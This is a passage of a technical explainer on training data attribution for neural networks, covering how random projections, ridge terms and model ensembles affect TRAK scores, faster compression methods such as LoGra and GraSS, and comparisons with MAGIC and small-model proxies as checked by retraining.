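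Measured errors are more encouraging. Hu and colleagues tested two models trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-2, each on 5,000 examples. The eigenvalues fell so quickly that the effective dimension was far below 5,000 for moderate λ. The 95th percentile of the error began to fall once k was about as large as the effective dimension.

### Leakage from new targets

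A new target's gradient usually has a part that no combination of training gradients can produce. Without projection, this part has no effect on the score, but projection mixes it with the rest of the gradient and adds an error that Hu and colleagues call leakage.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, one training gradient (1, 0) and a target gradient (0, 1). The gradients are perpendicular, so the true score is 0. If we project each gradient to a single number by subtracting its second entry from its first, the training gradient becomes 1 and the target gradient becomes −1. The projected curvature is 1, so the score is −1.

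If g′ has a part $g'_\perp$ outside the span of the training gradients, the leakage with a ridge term is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|\,\|g'_\perp\|\left(\frac1\lambda+\frac{2\mu_{\max}}{\lambda^2}\right)$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. For q targets at once, the proof needs a k of order (r + log(q/δ))/ε², where r is the rank of F. Extra targets therefore cost little, but the requirement is back to the rank instead of the effective dimension. The factor in brackets can also be large: it is 201 for λ = 1 and a largest eigenvalue of 100. In the experiments, leakage fell quickly as k grew, so the proof may ask for more than is necessary in practice.

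### How much each step of TRAK loses

Preserving the unprojected scores is useful only if those scores match the effects of retraining. Tong and colleagues compare each step of TRAK with the true leave-one-out effect. They assume that the training examples are independent draws from a model of the same form as the trained one, whose true parameter vector has length B. They consider two extreme kinds of target: one of the training examples itself, and a new example independent of all of them. The orders of magnitude, without constants and logarithmic factors, are:

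| Quantity | Effect of an example on itself | Effect on an independent target |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from linearising | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from the leave-one-out formula | B²/n^1.5 | B/n^1.5 |
| Score after projection | (B²/n) × (k/p) | (B/n) × √(k/p) |

The leave-one-out formula loses little accuracy, because its error is about √n times smaller than the effect it estimates, or about 100 times smaller for 10,000 examples.

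Linearising is much less accurate. Its error can be as large as the effect itself because, under these assumptions, the network curvature it ignores can be as large as the part TRAK keeps. But the error is large only where the true effect is large, so the scores of unrelated examples stay comparatively small.

Projection reduces large effects more than small ones. An example's score with itself is roughly a sum of p positive terms, one per direction, so keeping k random directions multiplies it by about k/p. For an unrelated target, the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the score's typical size is multiplied by only about √(k/p). Rescaling the projection matrix can't undo this, because any constant cancels against the matrix inverse in the score.

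Before projection, an example's effect on itself is about B times its effect on an unrelated target. Projecting from p dimensions down to k reduces this ratio to B√(k/p). If B = 100, keeping 1% of the dimensions reduces the ratio to about 10, and keeping 0.01% reduces it to about 1, where the two effects are the same size. Keeping them distinguishable requires k to be well above p/B².

Tong and colleagues simulated this with a 200-parameter, three-class classifier. The table compares the magnitudes of weak effects of examples on themselves (the 5th percentile) and strong effects on independent targets (the 95th percentile).

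| Quantity | Weak effects on themselves | Strong effects on independent targets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| After linearising | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| After the leave-one-out formula | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected, k = 150 | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projected, k = 100 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projected, k = 50 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projected, k = 20 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

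Linearising made these effects 1.6 to 1.8 times too large but kept the two groups apart. An overestimate makes sense for this classifier, because the log-odds curve downwards as a function of the parameters. Ignoring that curvature makes the training loss look too flat, so the parameters appear to move too far when an example is removed. After random projection to k = 50 dimensions, a quarter of the full number, the groups overlapped. The correlation between projected scores and true effects also dropped quickly as k fell.

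TRAK therefore doesn't preserve the exact ranking of training examples, although with a large enough k it can separate strongly influential examples from weak ones. Most real targets lie between the two extremes. As the correlation c between a target and a training example falls, the effect and the errors all shrink roughly in proportion to c, until the effect is no larger than that of an unrelated example. Results on CIFAR-10 were qualitatively similar to those from the simulations.

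The main theorems require fewer parameters than training examples, but BERT has about 2,200 parameters per training example in the QNLI experiments. For larger models, Tong and colleagues have only a preliminary analysis with a ridge term, in which projection shrinks the scores by the same factors. If these factors applied to BERT at k = 4,000, the ratio between strong and weak effects would fall by a factor of about 170.

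That estimate probably overstates the loss. The theory assumes similar curvature in every direction, but the eigenvalues that Hu and colleagues measured fell quickly. If most of a network's curvature lies in a few thousand directions, a k of a few thousand can preserve much more than the fraction k/p.

### Choosing k and λ

When Park and colleagues increased k on CIFAR-2, the LDS rose at first and then fell, although in theory a larger k should give better scores. The best k was larger for bigger ensembles. They suspected that projecting to few dimensions acts as regularisation, and that this benefit trades off against the loss of information.

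In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) traced the decline to the missing ridge term. At k = 8,192, TRAK performed poorly with a small λ. Once they tuned λ, the larger k gave the better LDS.

The rank of the projected matrix helps explain this. As k approaches n, the smallest eigenvalues of the matrix approach zero and their inverses become huge. If k exceeds n, the matrix has no inverse without a ridge term. A k of 8,192 would have exceeded n if the training sets had 5,000 examples, as they did when Hu and colleagues used the same software library.

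A very large λ causes the opposite problem. The ridge term outweighs the curvature, and the scores become plain gradient products, which are easy to preserve under projection but predict retraining poorly. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the LDS was usually highest at an intermediate λ, even though a larger λ brought the projected scores closer to the unprojected ones. They also point to evidence that low-curvature directions, which a ridge term suppresses, may matter for estimating true leave-one-out effects.

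Tuning λ by LDS requires retraining many models, but copying settings from another task is risky. Wang and colleagues found that computing scores after five epochs (passes through the training data) worked best for a small MNIST network but poorly for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2. In one setting, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence functions computed with an iterative solver.

They propose a rule for choosing λ that needs no retraining. For a target gradient g′, they compute

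$$t_s = g'^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-s}F g',\qquad \xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}}$$

for s = 1, 2 and 3. The indicator ξ lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when λ is so large that the inverse treats all directions alike, and it is small when the inverse treats them very differently. The rule averages ξ over a set of targets and picks the λ for which the average is closest to 0.5.

For the earlier matrix with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, if the target's squared gradient entry in each direction equals that direction's eigenvalue, the indicator is 0.20 for λ = 0.1, 0.43 for λ = 1 and 0.77 for λ = 10. Of these three values, the rule would give λ = 1.

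The theory behind the rule is incomplete. Wang and colleagues derive a condition under which raising λ still improves a version of the LDS, but computing one side of it requires retrained models. Their rule therefore uses only the other side, ξ, with a threshold of 0.5 based on experiments. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, because ξ changes sharply with λ in that range. Across six combinations of model, dataset and projection, the rule generally gave a much better LDS than λ = 0 and often came close to the best. It also worked for TRAK, although Wang and colleagues derived it for influence functions. Setting λ to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues did not work consistently.

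Hu and colleagues suggest first choosing λ using a large k and a small validation set, then setting k to a multiple of the effective dimension at that λ. A multiple between 10 and 100 was enough in their experiments. The first step needs retrained models because it uses the LDS, but the rule based on ξ could replace that step.

### Faster projections

A larger k also makes projection slower. With an ordinary dense matrix, each gradient takes about k × p multiplications. LoGra, which Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2025) introduced in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, reduces this by using the structure of a network's linear layers. For each token t, a layer's gradient is the product of two vectors: the layer's input $x_t$ and the gradient $\delta_t$ with respect to its output. LoGra projects the two vectors separately before multiplying them:

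$$\sum_t (P_{\text{out}}\,\delta_t)(P_{\text{in}}\,x_t)^\top$$

Using two small matrices saves arithmetic as well as memory, and LoGra never has to build the full gradient.

The drawback is a weaker accuracy guarantee. Hu and colleagues analyse this kind of projection for curvature matrices that split into an input factor and an output factor. Each of the two small projections has to be accurate by itself, so the total k grows like 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², where ε is the guaranteed error. Halving ε therefore requires 16 times the k, compared with four times for an ordinary projection.

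*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) instead exploits the many zeros in the gradients of individual examples. Its sparse projection adds each nonzero entry, with a random sign, to one randomly chosen output. For instance, it might compress (3, 0, 0, −2, 0, 1) to (2, 2) by flipping the signs of the −2 and the 1, then adding 3 and −1 to the first output and 2 to the second. The amount of arithmetic depends on the number of nonzero entries, not on k.

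GraSS saves more time by keeping only a small, fixed subset of the gradient's entries, called a mask, and applying the sparse projection to those. The mask can be random, or an optimiser can choose it so that plain gradient products change as little as possible. The following results are for TRAK with k = 8,192, using a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 and a Music Transformer, a network that generates piano music. The times cover compression only.

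| Compression | CIFAR-2 LDS | Seconds | Music LDS | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast dense transform | 0.475 | 81.9 | 0.401 | 269.9 |
| Sparse projection | 0.475 | 17.5 | 0.386 | 21.3 |
| GraSS with a random mask | 0.455 | 0.4 | 0.341 | 2.7 |
| Random mask alone | 0.424 | 0.1 | 0.147 | 0.5 |

On CIFAR-2, GraSS was about 200 times as fast as the dense transform and lost 0.02 in LDS. On music it was 100 times as fast but lost 0.06, or 15% of the score. The sparse projection without a mask is the safer choice when accuracy matters more than speed. The music scores were still rising with k, and the dense transform's score rose from 0.291 at k = 2,048 to 0.359 at k = 4,096.

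Sparse projection is slow on the short vectors that LoGra compresses. A variant called FactGraSS therefore masks each layer's input and output gradient, multiplies them to form a small gradient, and applies the sparse projection to it. On GPT2-small, with k = 4,096 per layer, FactGraSS with a random mask took 6.3 seconds and reached an LDS of 0.236, compared with 22.2 seconds and 0.234 for LoGra.

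A random mask alone did just as well on GPT2-small, reaching an LDS of 0.239 in 5.6 seconds, even though it had failed badly on music. Nobody has explained why discarding most of the gradient at random works so well on some networks.

The advantage of FactGraSS was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters. FactGraSS compressed about 74,000 tokens per second, 2.7 times as many as LoGra. But computing the gradients takes most of the time, so computing and storing the compressed gradients was only about 18% faster overall. At the measured speeds, processing a billion tokens on one GPU would take about 32 hours with FactGraSS and 38 with LoGra.

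Hu, Melkonian and colleagues didn't check the Llama scores by retraining. Instead, they gave an example. For a prompt about improving data privacy, one of the ten highest-scoring texts was about jailed journalists and mentioned the privacy policies of news websites. They picked it as the most relevant after filtering out texts such as error messages, which often score high only because their gradients are large.

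## Why average scores over several trained models?

Two networks trained on the same images with different seeds can classify the same photograph differently. One might give the correct label "boat" a margin of 2 and the other a margin of −0.5. Both runs have the same inclusion vector, so a datamodel predicts the same margin for both, whatever its weights. Other attribution scores can't explain the difference of 2.5 either, because both runs used the same training examples.

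TRAK computes its scores from a trained network's gradients and probabilities, so changing the random seed changes the scores even if the training set stays the same. Averaging the scores over several networks reduces this noise.

### One model or the average model?

Suppose that removing a certain training image raises the margin on the boat by 1 for half of all seeds and lowers it by 1 for the other half. Datamodels and TRAK both estimate the average effect, so an ideal version of either would give this image a score of zero, even though removing it changes the margin in every run. That score is right for someone deciding which data to use in the next training run, but it would mislead someone asking why a model already in use mislabelled the boat.

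If the seed stays fixed, retraining without the image gives a single result, so the question about one model has a definite answer. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that predicting this answer is harder than predicting the average over models. Perfect single-model predictions could be averaged over many seeds to predict the average perfectly, but a perfect prediction of the average doesn't reveal how any particular model would have changed.

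The usual test of attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), favours scores averaged over several models. *ExPLAIND* (2025), which computes the influence of training data on one specific run, notes that the LDS evaluates scores for the average run. A single-model method could therefore get a low LDS because it is inaccurate, or because its model responds to data differently from most.

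Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the average as only one way to summarize how a model's outputs vary over seeds. They also measure how much removing a training example changes the variance of the outputs, or how far it shifts their whole distribution, using the Wasserstein distance. In a dataset of handwritten digits, they found examples whose removal was predicted to change the variance a lot but the mean very little, and retraining confirmed this. A datamodel would give these examples small weights, even though removing them could make the outputs vary more or less between seeds.

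### How TRAK averages

TRAK trains M networks, each on a different random subset. It then averages the two factors of its score separately and multiplies the averages:

$$\tau_i=\Big(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi_j(z)^\top(\Phi_j^\top\Phi_j)^{-1}\phi_{j,i}\Big)\Big(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}(1-p_{j,i})\Big)$$

Here j labels the network, and each network has its own projection matrix. Suppose two networks give a training example coefficients of 0.6 and 0.2, and their values of 1 − p are 0.1 and 0.5. TRAK averages the coefficients and the values of 1 − p separately, then multiplies the two averages, so its score is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Multiplying within each network first would give scores of 0.06 and 0.10, which average to 0.08.

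Park and colleagues averaged the coefficients and the 1 − p terms separately across models, mainly for numerical stability. If a network is so confident that 1 − p rounds to zero, its finished score is zero whatever its coefficient, but separate averaging still includes that coefficient. On CIFAR-2, separate averaging gave an LDS of 0.499, compared with 0.416 for averaging finished scores.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* drops the probability factor because very large logits turned many of the factor's entries into zeros. This didn't make the predictions worse and often improved them. But on CIFAR-2, dropping the factor lowered the LDS to 0.391, so the better choice probably depends on how confident the networks are.

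Averaging too early lowers the LDS much more. When Park and colleagues averaged the tables of gradient products between training examples first and then applied the formula once, the LDS fell to 0.120.

TRAK uses models trained on random subsets of the data because the effect of a duplicate or otherwise redundant example shows up only in subsets that lack the other copies. Training on subsets should also bring TRAK scores closer to datamodel weights, which average over random subsets too.

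TRAK follows this argument only in part. The leave-one-out formula strictly applies only to examples that the network trained on, but Park and colleagues got marginally better results by using every network to score every example. The matrix Φ also contains all n examples, so duplicates still share credit within each network. The subset affects the scores only through the trained parameters, which determine the gradients and probabilities. The paper's ablations don't compare training on subsets with training on the full set, so it is unclear how much the subsets help.

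### How many models are enough?

On CIFAR-2, TRAK's LDS was 0.096 with one network and 0.516 with 100. Vary and colleagues give a formula for this kind of growth. Let ν be the variance of the noise in one network's predictions across subsets, divided by the variance of the noise-free predictions. For an average of M independent networks,

$$\mathrm{LDS}_M\approx\frac{\mathrm{LDS}_\infty}{\sqrt{1+\nu/M}}$$

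where $\mathrm{LDS}_\infty$ is the limit for a very large ensemble. The formula is for Pearson correlations, but the Spearman version behaves almost the same way.

Estimating ν takes only the scores from a few networks, because the noise-free part cancels when one subtracts one network's predictions from another's. Equivalently, if r is the correlation between two networks' predictions for the same target, then ν = 1/r − 1. For subsets of a fixed size, r is also the correlation between the two lists of scores. A user can therefore find out whether more networks would help before paying for any retraining to measure the LDS. The formula gives these shares of the limit:

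| Correlation between two networks' scores | 1 network | 5 networks | 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 91% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 60% | 83% |
| 0.025 | 16% | 34% | 58% |

The CIFAR-2 results fit the last row. The scores of 0.096 for one network and 0.516 for 100 imply a ν of about 39 and a limit of about 0.61. With those values, the formula predicts 0.205 for five networks, close to the 0.203 that Park and colleagues reported. The match is partly luck, since TRAK doesn't average finished scores and the experiments may have used different settings. But it suggests that two networks' TRAK scores for the same photograph are almost unrelated, and that using more than 100 networks would still improve the results.

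Vary and colleagues predicted the LDS of larger ensembles from two members. The predictions were within 0.008 of the measured values on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on Wikipedia text. Single-network TRAK scores on CIFAR-10 were so noisy that the prediction needed five members.

Averaging helps little when the networks' scores already agree. It also can't correct an error that all the scores share, such as one caused by a poor formula. For example, TracIn's plain gradient products reached an LDS of only 0.056 on CIFAR-2, even with 100 networks.

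Attribution scores can differ between trained models even when the seed has little effect on the models' outputs. On QNLI, seeds cause only a small part of the variation between retrained models, yet Park and colleagues report an LDS of 0.416 for TRAK with ten models and 0.589 with 100. Other settings may account for some of that gap, but TRAK's random projections add noise to the scores even when the trained models behave alike.

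### Checkpoints from the same run

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's parameters saved during training. Park and colleagues computed TRAK scores for CIFAR-10 from 100 checkpoints, varying how many separate training runs the checkpoints came from.

| Independent runs | LDS with 100 checkpoints |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.329 |
| 6 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 0.355 |

Using ten training runs instead of 100 barely reduces TRAK's accuracy. TRAK still has to compute the gradients 100 times, so the reduction in training matters most when training takes most of the compute.

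Stopping training early also reduces the compute needed. With 100 separate networks and a smaller k, the LDS was 0.308 after 25 epochs, 0.293 after 15 and 0.265 after ten, but only 0.100 after one.

Using several checkpoints from one training run improves attribution less than using several independently trained models. In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on handwritten digits and got an LDS of 0.122 from its final parameters. Using five checkpoints from that run raised the LDS to 0.188, and using five independently trained networks raised it to 0.275.

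### Dropout masks and adapters

Deng and colleagues wanted to get many different networks from one trained network. Their first method was to leave dropout on while computing TRAK's gradients and probabilities, although it is normally turned off after training. Each random choice of parts to switch off, called a mask, gives a slightly different network without further training.

Averaging scores over five trained networks with dropout masks worked better than averaging over 25 independent networks on the digits and on CIFAR-2, with 80% less training time. For a Music Transformer, one network with dropout masks worked better than ten independent ones.

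Much of the improvement comes from averaging over projections rather than from dropout. TRAK draws a new projection matrix for every pass, so averaging over 25 dropout masks also averages over 25 projections. On the digits, Deng and colleagues separated the two effects by repeating the passes with dropout off.

| Method | LDS, 1 network | LDS, 3 networks | LDS, 5 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass per network | 0.122 | 0.217 | 0.275 |
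| 25 passes, new projections only | 0.217 | 0.351 | 0.413 |
| 25 passes, new projections and masks | 0.316 | 0.458 | 0.502 |

New projections account for about half of the total gain with one network and about 60% with five. Averaging over projections removes noise that TRAK's compression adds, so a larger projection dimension k with a well-chosen ridge term might give some of the same gain. Dropout has a separate benefit. Influence functions in the same study used no random projection, and one network with dropout masks still matched ten independent networks.

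The masks save training time but add gradient computations. Using 25 masks on each of five networks means computing every training example's gradient 125 times. One variant uses the masks only for the probabilities and takes the gradients from the original networks. It was similarly accurate and cut attribution time by about half.

The second method uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra parameters trained while the original network stays unchanged. Deng and colleagues trained a Music Transformer on 5,000 piano sequences for ten epochs, then trained several adapters on random halves of the data for ten more epochs. One base network with three adapters had about the same LDS as five independent networks, with 78.4% less training time, 60.5% less time to compute the scores, and 79.6% fewer parameters to store.

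The adapter result comes from one network with 13 million parameters. The LDS in that study also relied on only 50 retrained models, so small differences between ensembles may be noise.

Variants made from the same base network with masks or adapters share the effects of its seed, so averaging them can't remove those effects. With I base networks and L variants of each, the noise variance is roughly a/I + b/(IL), where a is the part shared by variants of the same network and b is the part that differs between them. Adding base networks shrinks both terms, but adding variants shrinks only the second. In the digits experiment, three networks with only new projections scored higher (0.351) than one network with both new projections and masks (0.316).

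### What to do with one expensive model

Averaging scores over several random projection matrices takes the least compute, and the average can then include different dropout masks or saved checkpoints if they are available. This makes the scores less noisy, but they still depend on the seed of the one training run.

For questions about that particular model, it is better to differentiate its output through the entire training run, as Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC does. This requires a reproducible run and a separate backward pass for each target. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of backward passes. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can compute the scores for a weighted combination of targets. The method computes scores for a few informative combinations and uses them to estimate every target's scores,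 with one extra forward pass for each backward pass.

The best combinations depend on whether the goal is a low total squared error or a high average LDS. Targets with large scores dominate the total squared error, while every target counts equally in the average LDS. Chen and colleagues therefore have a separate selection rule for each goal. Each rule beat the existing alternatives at its goal, both on CIFAR-10 and for a language model with 92 million parameters.

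People who fine-tune a large model themselves can limit both training and attribution to an adapter, though the scores then cover only the fine-tuning data. The paper on *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), recommends this to reduce computation and suggests averaging over several runs to improve accuracy. People can also use an ensemble of small networks trained on the same data, since *Small-to-Large Generalization* found similar influences across model sizes. The ensemble can estimate average effects, but not effects specific to one large model.

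In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), even TRAK scores from untrained, randomly initialised networks had an LDS significantly above zero, and larger ensembles raised it. Using untrained networks is a last resort for people who have the data but can't afford any training.

Someone who has only the finished parameters can't reconstruct how the original training run would have gone without a given example. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* proposes instead training the finished model a little further, once on all the data and once without that example, and comparing the results. The difference measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example. It can be small even for an example that mattered a great deal in the original training, because the model had already learned from it before this further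 training.

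## How accurate are projected-gradient scores when they are checked by retraining?

In 2023, TRAK predicted the outputs of retrained networks better than datamodels that had taken over 100 times as much computation. Its predictions still weren't very accurate, with an LDS of 0.19 to 0.42. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. Since then, a method that differentiates through the whole training run has come close to an LDS of 1 for individual models. For language-model pretraining, though, the best published scores are below 0.2.

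### The evaluation in 2023

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on four tasks: ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10, a larger ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and BERT on 50,000 examples from QNLI. They measured the LDS as described earlier, using 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, with five models trained on each subset and 2,000 targets. Times are for a single A100 GPU.

| Task | TRAK models | TRAK minutes | TRAK LDS | Datamodel models | Datamodel minutes | Datamodel LDS |
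|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5 | 3 | 0.203 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | 10 | 640 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |

All the methods were tested against the same retrained models. The datamodels took between 125 and 275 times as much GPU time as TRAK and still had a lower LDS. The LDS never exceeded 0.08 for TracIn or 0.12 for influence functions. The influence functions were a weak baseline because they used only the gradients of the network's last layer. Including more layers made the computation diverge or run out of memory.

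Datamodels can score higher than TRAK when they are fitted to enough retrained networks. By rough estimates, TRAK with 100 networks reached 46% of the maximum LDS that seed noise allows on CIFAR-10 (0.355 out of 0.77), while datamodels fitted to 100,000 networks reached two thirds.

The same correction narrows the gap between tasks. Dividing by the maximum raises TRAK's score from 0.271 to about 0.35 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.416 to 0.42 on QNLI, where seeds matter much less. Squaring the corrected correlations shows that TRAK explained about 12% of the variation between subsets on CIFAR-10 and 18% on QNLI.

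TRAK's scores for individual examples correlated only weakly with datamodel weights. Among the CIFAR-10 training images with nonzero datamodel weights, the rank correlation was 0.26 with 100 networks and 0.19 with 20. For TracIn and influence functions, it was 0.03 or less. Noise in both sets of scores probably explains some of the disagreement.

### Removing the highest-scoring examples

Park and colleagues also removed chosen examples and retrained. Like Ilyas and colleagues before them, they searched for small groups of CIFAR-10 images whose removal flips a prediction. TRAK scores from 100 networks worked about as well for this as datamodels fitted to 50,000 networks.

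*TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale* tested the scores on CLIP models trained on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, with 100 image–caption pairs as targets. For each target, it removed the training pairs with the highest TRAK scores, retrained ten times, and measured how far the model's similarity score for the target's image and caption fell. The drops are scaled so that 1 equals the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of similarity in the dataset. Removing 400 pairs, less than 0.5% of the training set, lowered the similarity by 0.36. Removing the 400 pairs that CLIP represented as most similar to the target lowered it by only 0.11, and removing the pairs TracIn scored highest had no significant effect.

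In the third experiment, Park and colleagues traced facts in mT5, a language model they trained further on short texts called abstracts. An existing benchmark lists the abstracts that state each fact. They scored each method's ranking of the abstracts by the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct abstract always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. TRAK scored 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model.

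Retraining reversed the order of TRAK and BM25. Park and colleagues chose 50 questions that the model had learned to answer, then retrained the model without the abstracts that each method ranked highest for those questions. Accuracy fell by 34% when they removed TRAK's choices and by 10% when they removed BM25's. Removing the abstracts that the benchmark lists as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 12%.

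The model must therefore be able to learn many of the facts from other abstracts. It might combine "The largest pyramid is in Giza" with "Giza is a city in Egypt". It might also learn a pattern from examples such as "a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian", and so answer that a person from Korea is Korean. The benchmark's labels may contain errors too, although Park and colleagues doubt that errors alone explain such a large difference. Keyword search is good at finding text that supports an answer, but that text may not be what led the model to give the answer.

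### Differentiating through the training run

TRAK uses only trained parameters to approximate how training would have responded to different data. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, uses the training run itself. It gives every training example a weight of 1 in the loss and computes exactly how the final output would respond to a tiny change in each weight. This derivative is the influence function, which MAGIC computes without an approximate Hessian or random projection.

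Training is a chain of updates, so the chain rule applies. Let $s_t$ be the state after t steps, meaning the parameters and anything else the optimiser stores, and let w be the list of example weights. The derivative of the output f is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial w}$$

where T is the number of steps and the last factor includes only the direct effect of the weights on a single update, with the previous state held fixed. The computation starts from the finished model and works backwards. At each step, it adds that step's contribution and then works out how the output depends on the state one step earlier.

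Suppose a model's output is its single parameter, which starts at 0. Training moves the parameter halfway towards the first example, 2, and then halfway towards the second, 4, so it goes from 0 to 1 and then to 2.5. Each example has a weight that multiplies the move it causes. The second move was 1.5, so the derivative of the output with respect to the second example's weight is 1.5. The first move was 1, but the second step halves any earlier change in the parameter, so the derivative for the first example's weight is 0.5.

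Removing either number alone changes the result by exactly these amounts. Removing both lowers it by 2.5, although the derivatives add up to only 2. MAGIC's derivatives are exact, but it still predicts a group's effect by adding them up.

The backward pass needs the training states in reverse order, and a long run has too many to store. MAGIC stores a few and recomputes the others as needed. For T training steps, the number of stored states is proportional to log T and the extra computation is proportional to T log T. In practice, computing the scores for one target takes three to five times as long as training the model.

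### How much better is MAGIC than TRAK?

Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC, another approximation to influence functions. They removed random parts of the training set and retrained with the same seed, so only the data changed. When they removed 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with an adapter, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also did far better than both on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text.

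The test compared all three methods against the same retrained models, but the fixed seed favours MAGIC because its derivatives describe the exact run that the test repeats with less data. TRAK instead estimates an average over seeds. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from this difference in what they estimate and how much from TRAK's approximations.

MAGIC's accuracy fell somewhat as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more training data, up to 20%. Its derivative gives a linear approximation of the output near the full training set, and the true output departs from that approximation as more examples are removed. Since MAGIC predicted small removals almost perfectly, Ilyas and Engstrom argue that it is close to the best a linear predictor can do there.

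Whether MAGIC or TRAK is faster depends on the number of targets, because MAGIC has to repeat its backward pass for every target, whereas TRAK does most of its work once. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC took 15 minutes for one target, and Ilyas and Engstrom put TRAK and EK-FAC at 20 to 100 times slower. At those speeds, TRAK becomes faster overall somewhere between 20 and 100 targets. Park and colleagues ran a 20-network version of TRAK in 20 minutes, which would be faster than MAGIC from the second target onwards. MAGIC would take about 500 hours for the 2,000 targets in their evaluation.

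MAGIC also works only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom had to adjust theirs, for example by adding a small constant inside a square root in the Adam optimiser. Another fix is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned from the data in those steps.

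### Scores from small models

Attribution would take much less compute if scores from a small model held for a large one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* tested this with TRAK on image networks of many widths. It computed scores from networks of each size but always used the LDS to measure how well those scores predicted the largest network's behavior, so differences in the LDS reflect only the size of the network used to compute the scores.

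On ImageNet, the largest network had about 100 million parameters, and its own scores had an LDS of 0.21. Scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of at least 0.19. On CIFAR-10, where the largest network had about a billion parameters, the LDS dropped sharply only for networks more than 1,000 times smaller.

Small networks preserve most of TRAK's signal in these results, but that signal is weak to begin with, at an LDS of 0.21. TRAK may be capturing what all the networks share, such as which images look alike. A more accurate method could depend more on details that change with network size, and *Small-to-Large Generalization* says that the trade-off could differ for better estimators.

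For language models, the same paper compared whole training sets instead of individual examples. It used ten text collections, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by selection methods, to train models of several sizes, and measured each model's loss on six test sets. Models with 57 million parameters generally ranked the collections much as models with 760 million did, with 175 times less training compute. This held even on some tests where the small models' answers were no better than random guesses.

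The agreement was weaker for 40-million-parameter models on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. It also varied between test questions. Swapping Wikipedia for another source changes a model far more than removing one passage does, so these results are weak evidence about attribution to individual passages.

### Choosing text with DsDm

DsDm, Engstrom and colleagues' method for selecting training text, uses TRAK scores from a small model to choose text for training a larger one. Each score estimates how a candidate text affects the log-odds of the correct word or word part, averaged over a passage. DsDm averages each candidate's scores over a set of target examples and keeps the candidates with the highest averages.

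Selecting text by score is a demanding test of the scores, because the top-scoring passages are very different from a random subset. Averaging over many targets probably contributed to DsDm's good results, since errors specific to one target partly cancel.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* tested how small the scoring model can be. Models with between 125 and 760 million parameters scored about 160 billion tokens of text, and a 760-million-parameter model was then trained on each model's selection. On SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, every selection clearly beat randomly chosen text. The improvement started to shrink only when the scoring model's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's.

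Scoring the text took far more computation than training the models used to score it. By the paper's estimates, training the 760-million-parameter model took about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations and using it to score the text took 2.6 × 10²¹, or 38 times as many. Training was therefore less than 3% of the total, although Park and colleagues had expected it to dominate for large models. The model trained on about 7.5 million passages, but TRAK had to compute and project a gradient for all 80 million candidates. Using the 125-million-parameter model instead cut the total by a factor of six.

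### Language-model pretraining in 2026

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses no parameter gradients. Its two-stage method keeps the trained model fixed and works with its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text.

1. Draw several hundred random subsets of the training data. For each, train a small add-on, called a steering operator, that uses the model's activations to adjust its predictions. The adjustment should improve predictions on the subset's text and leave predictions on other text mostly unchanged.
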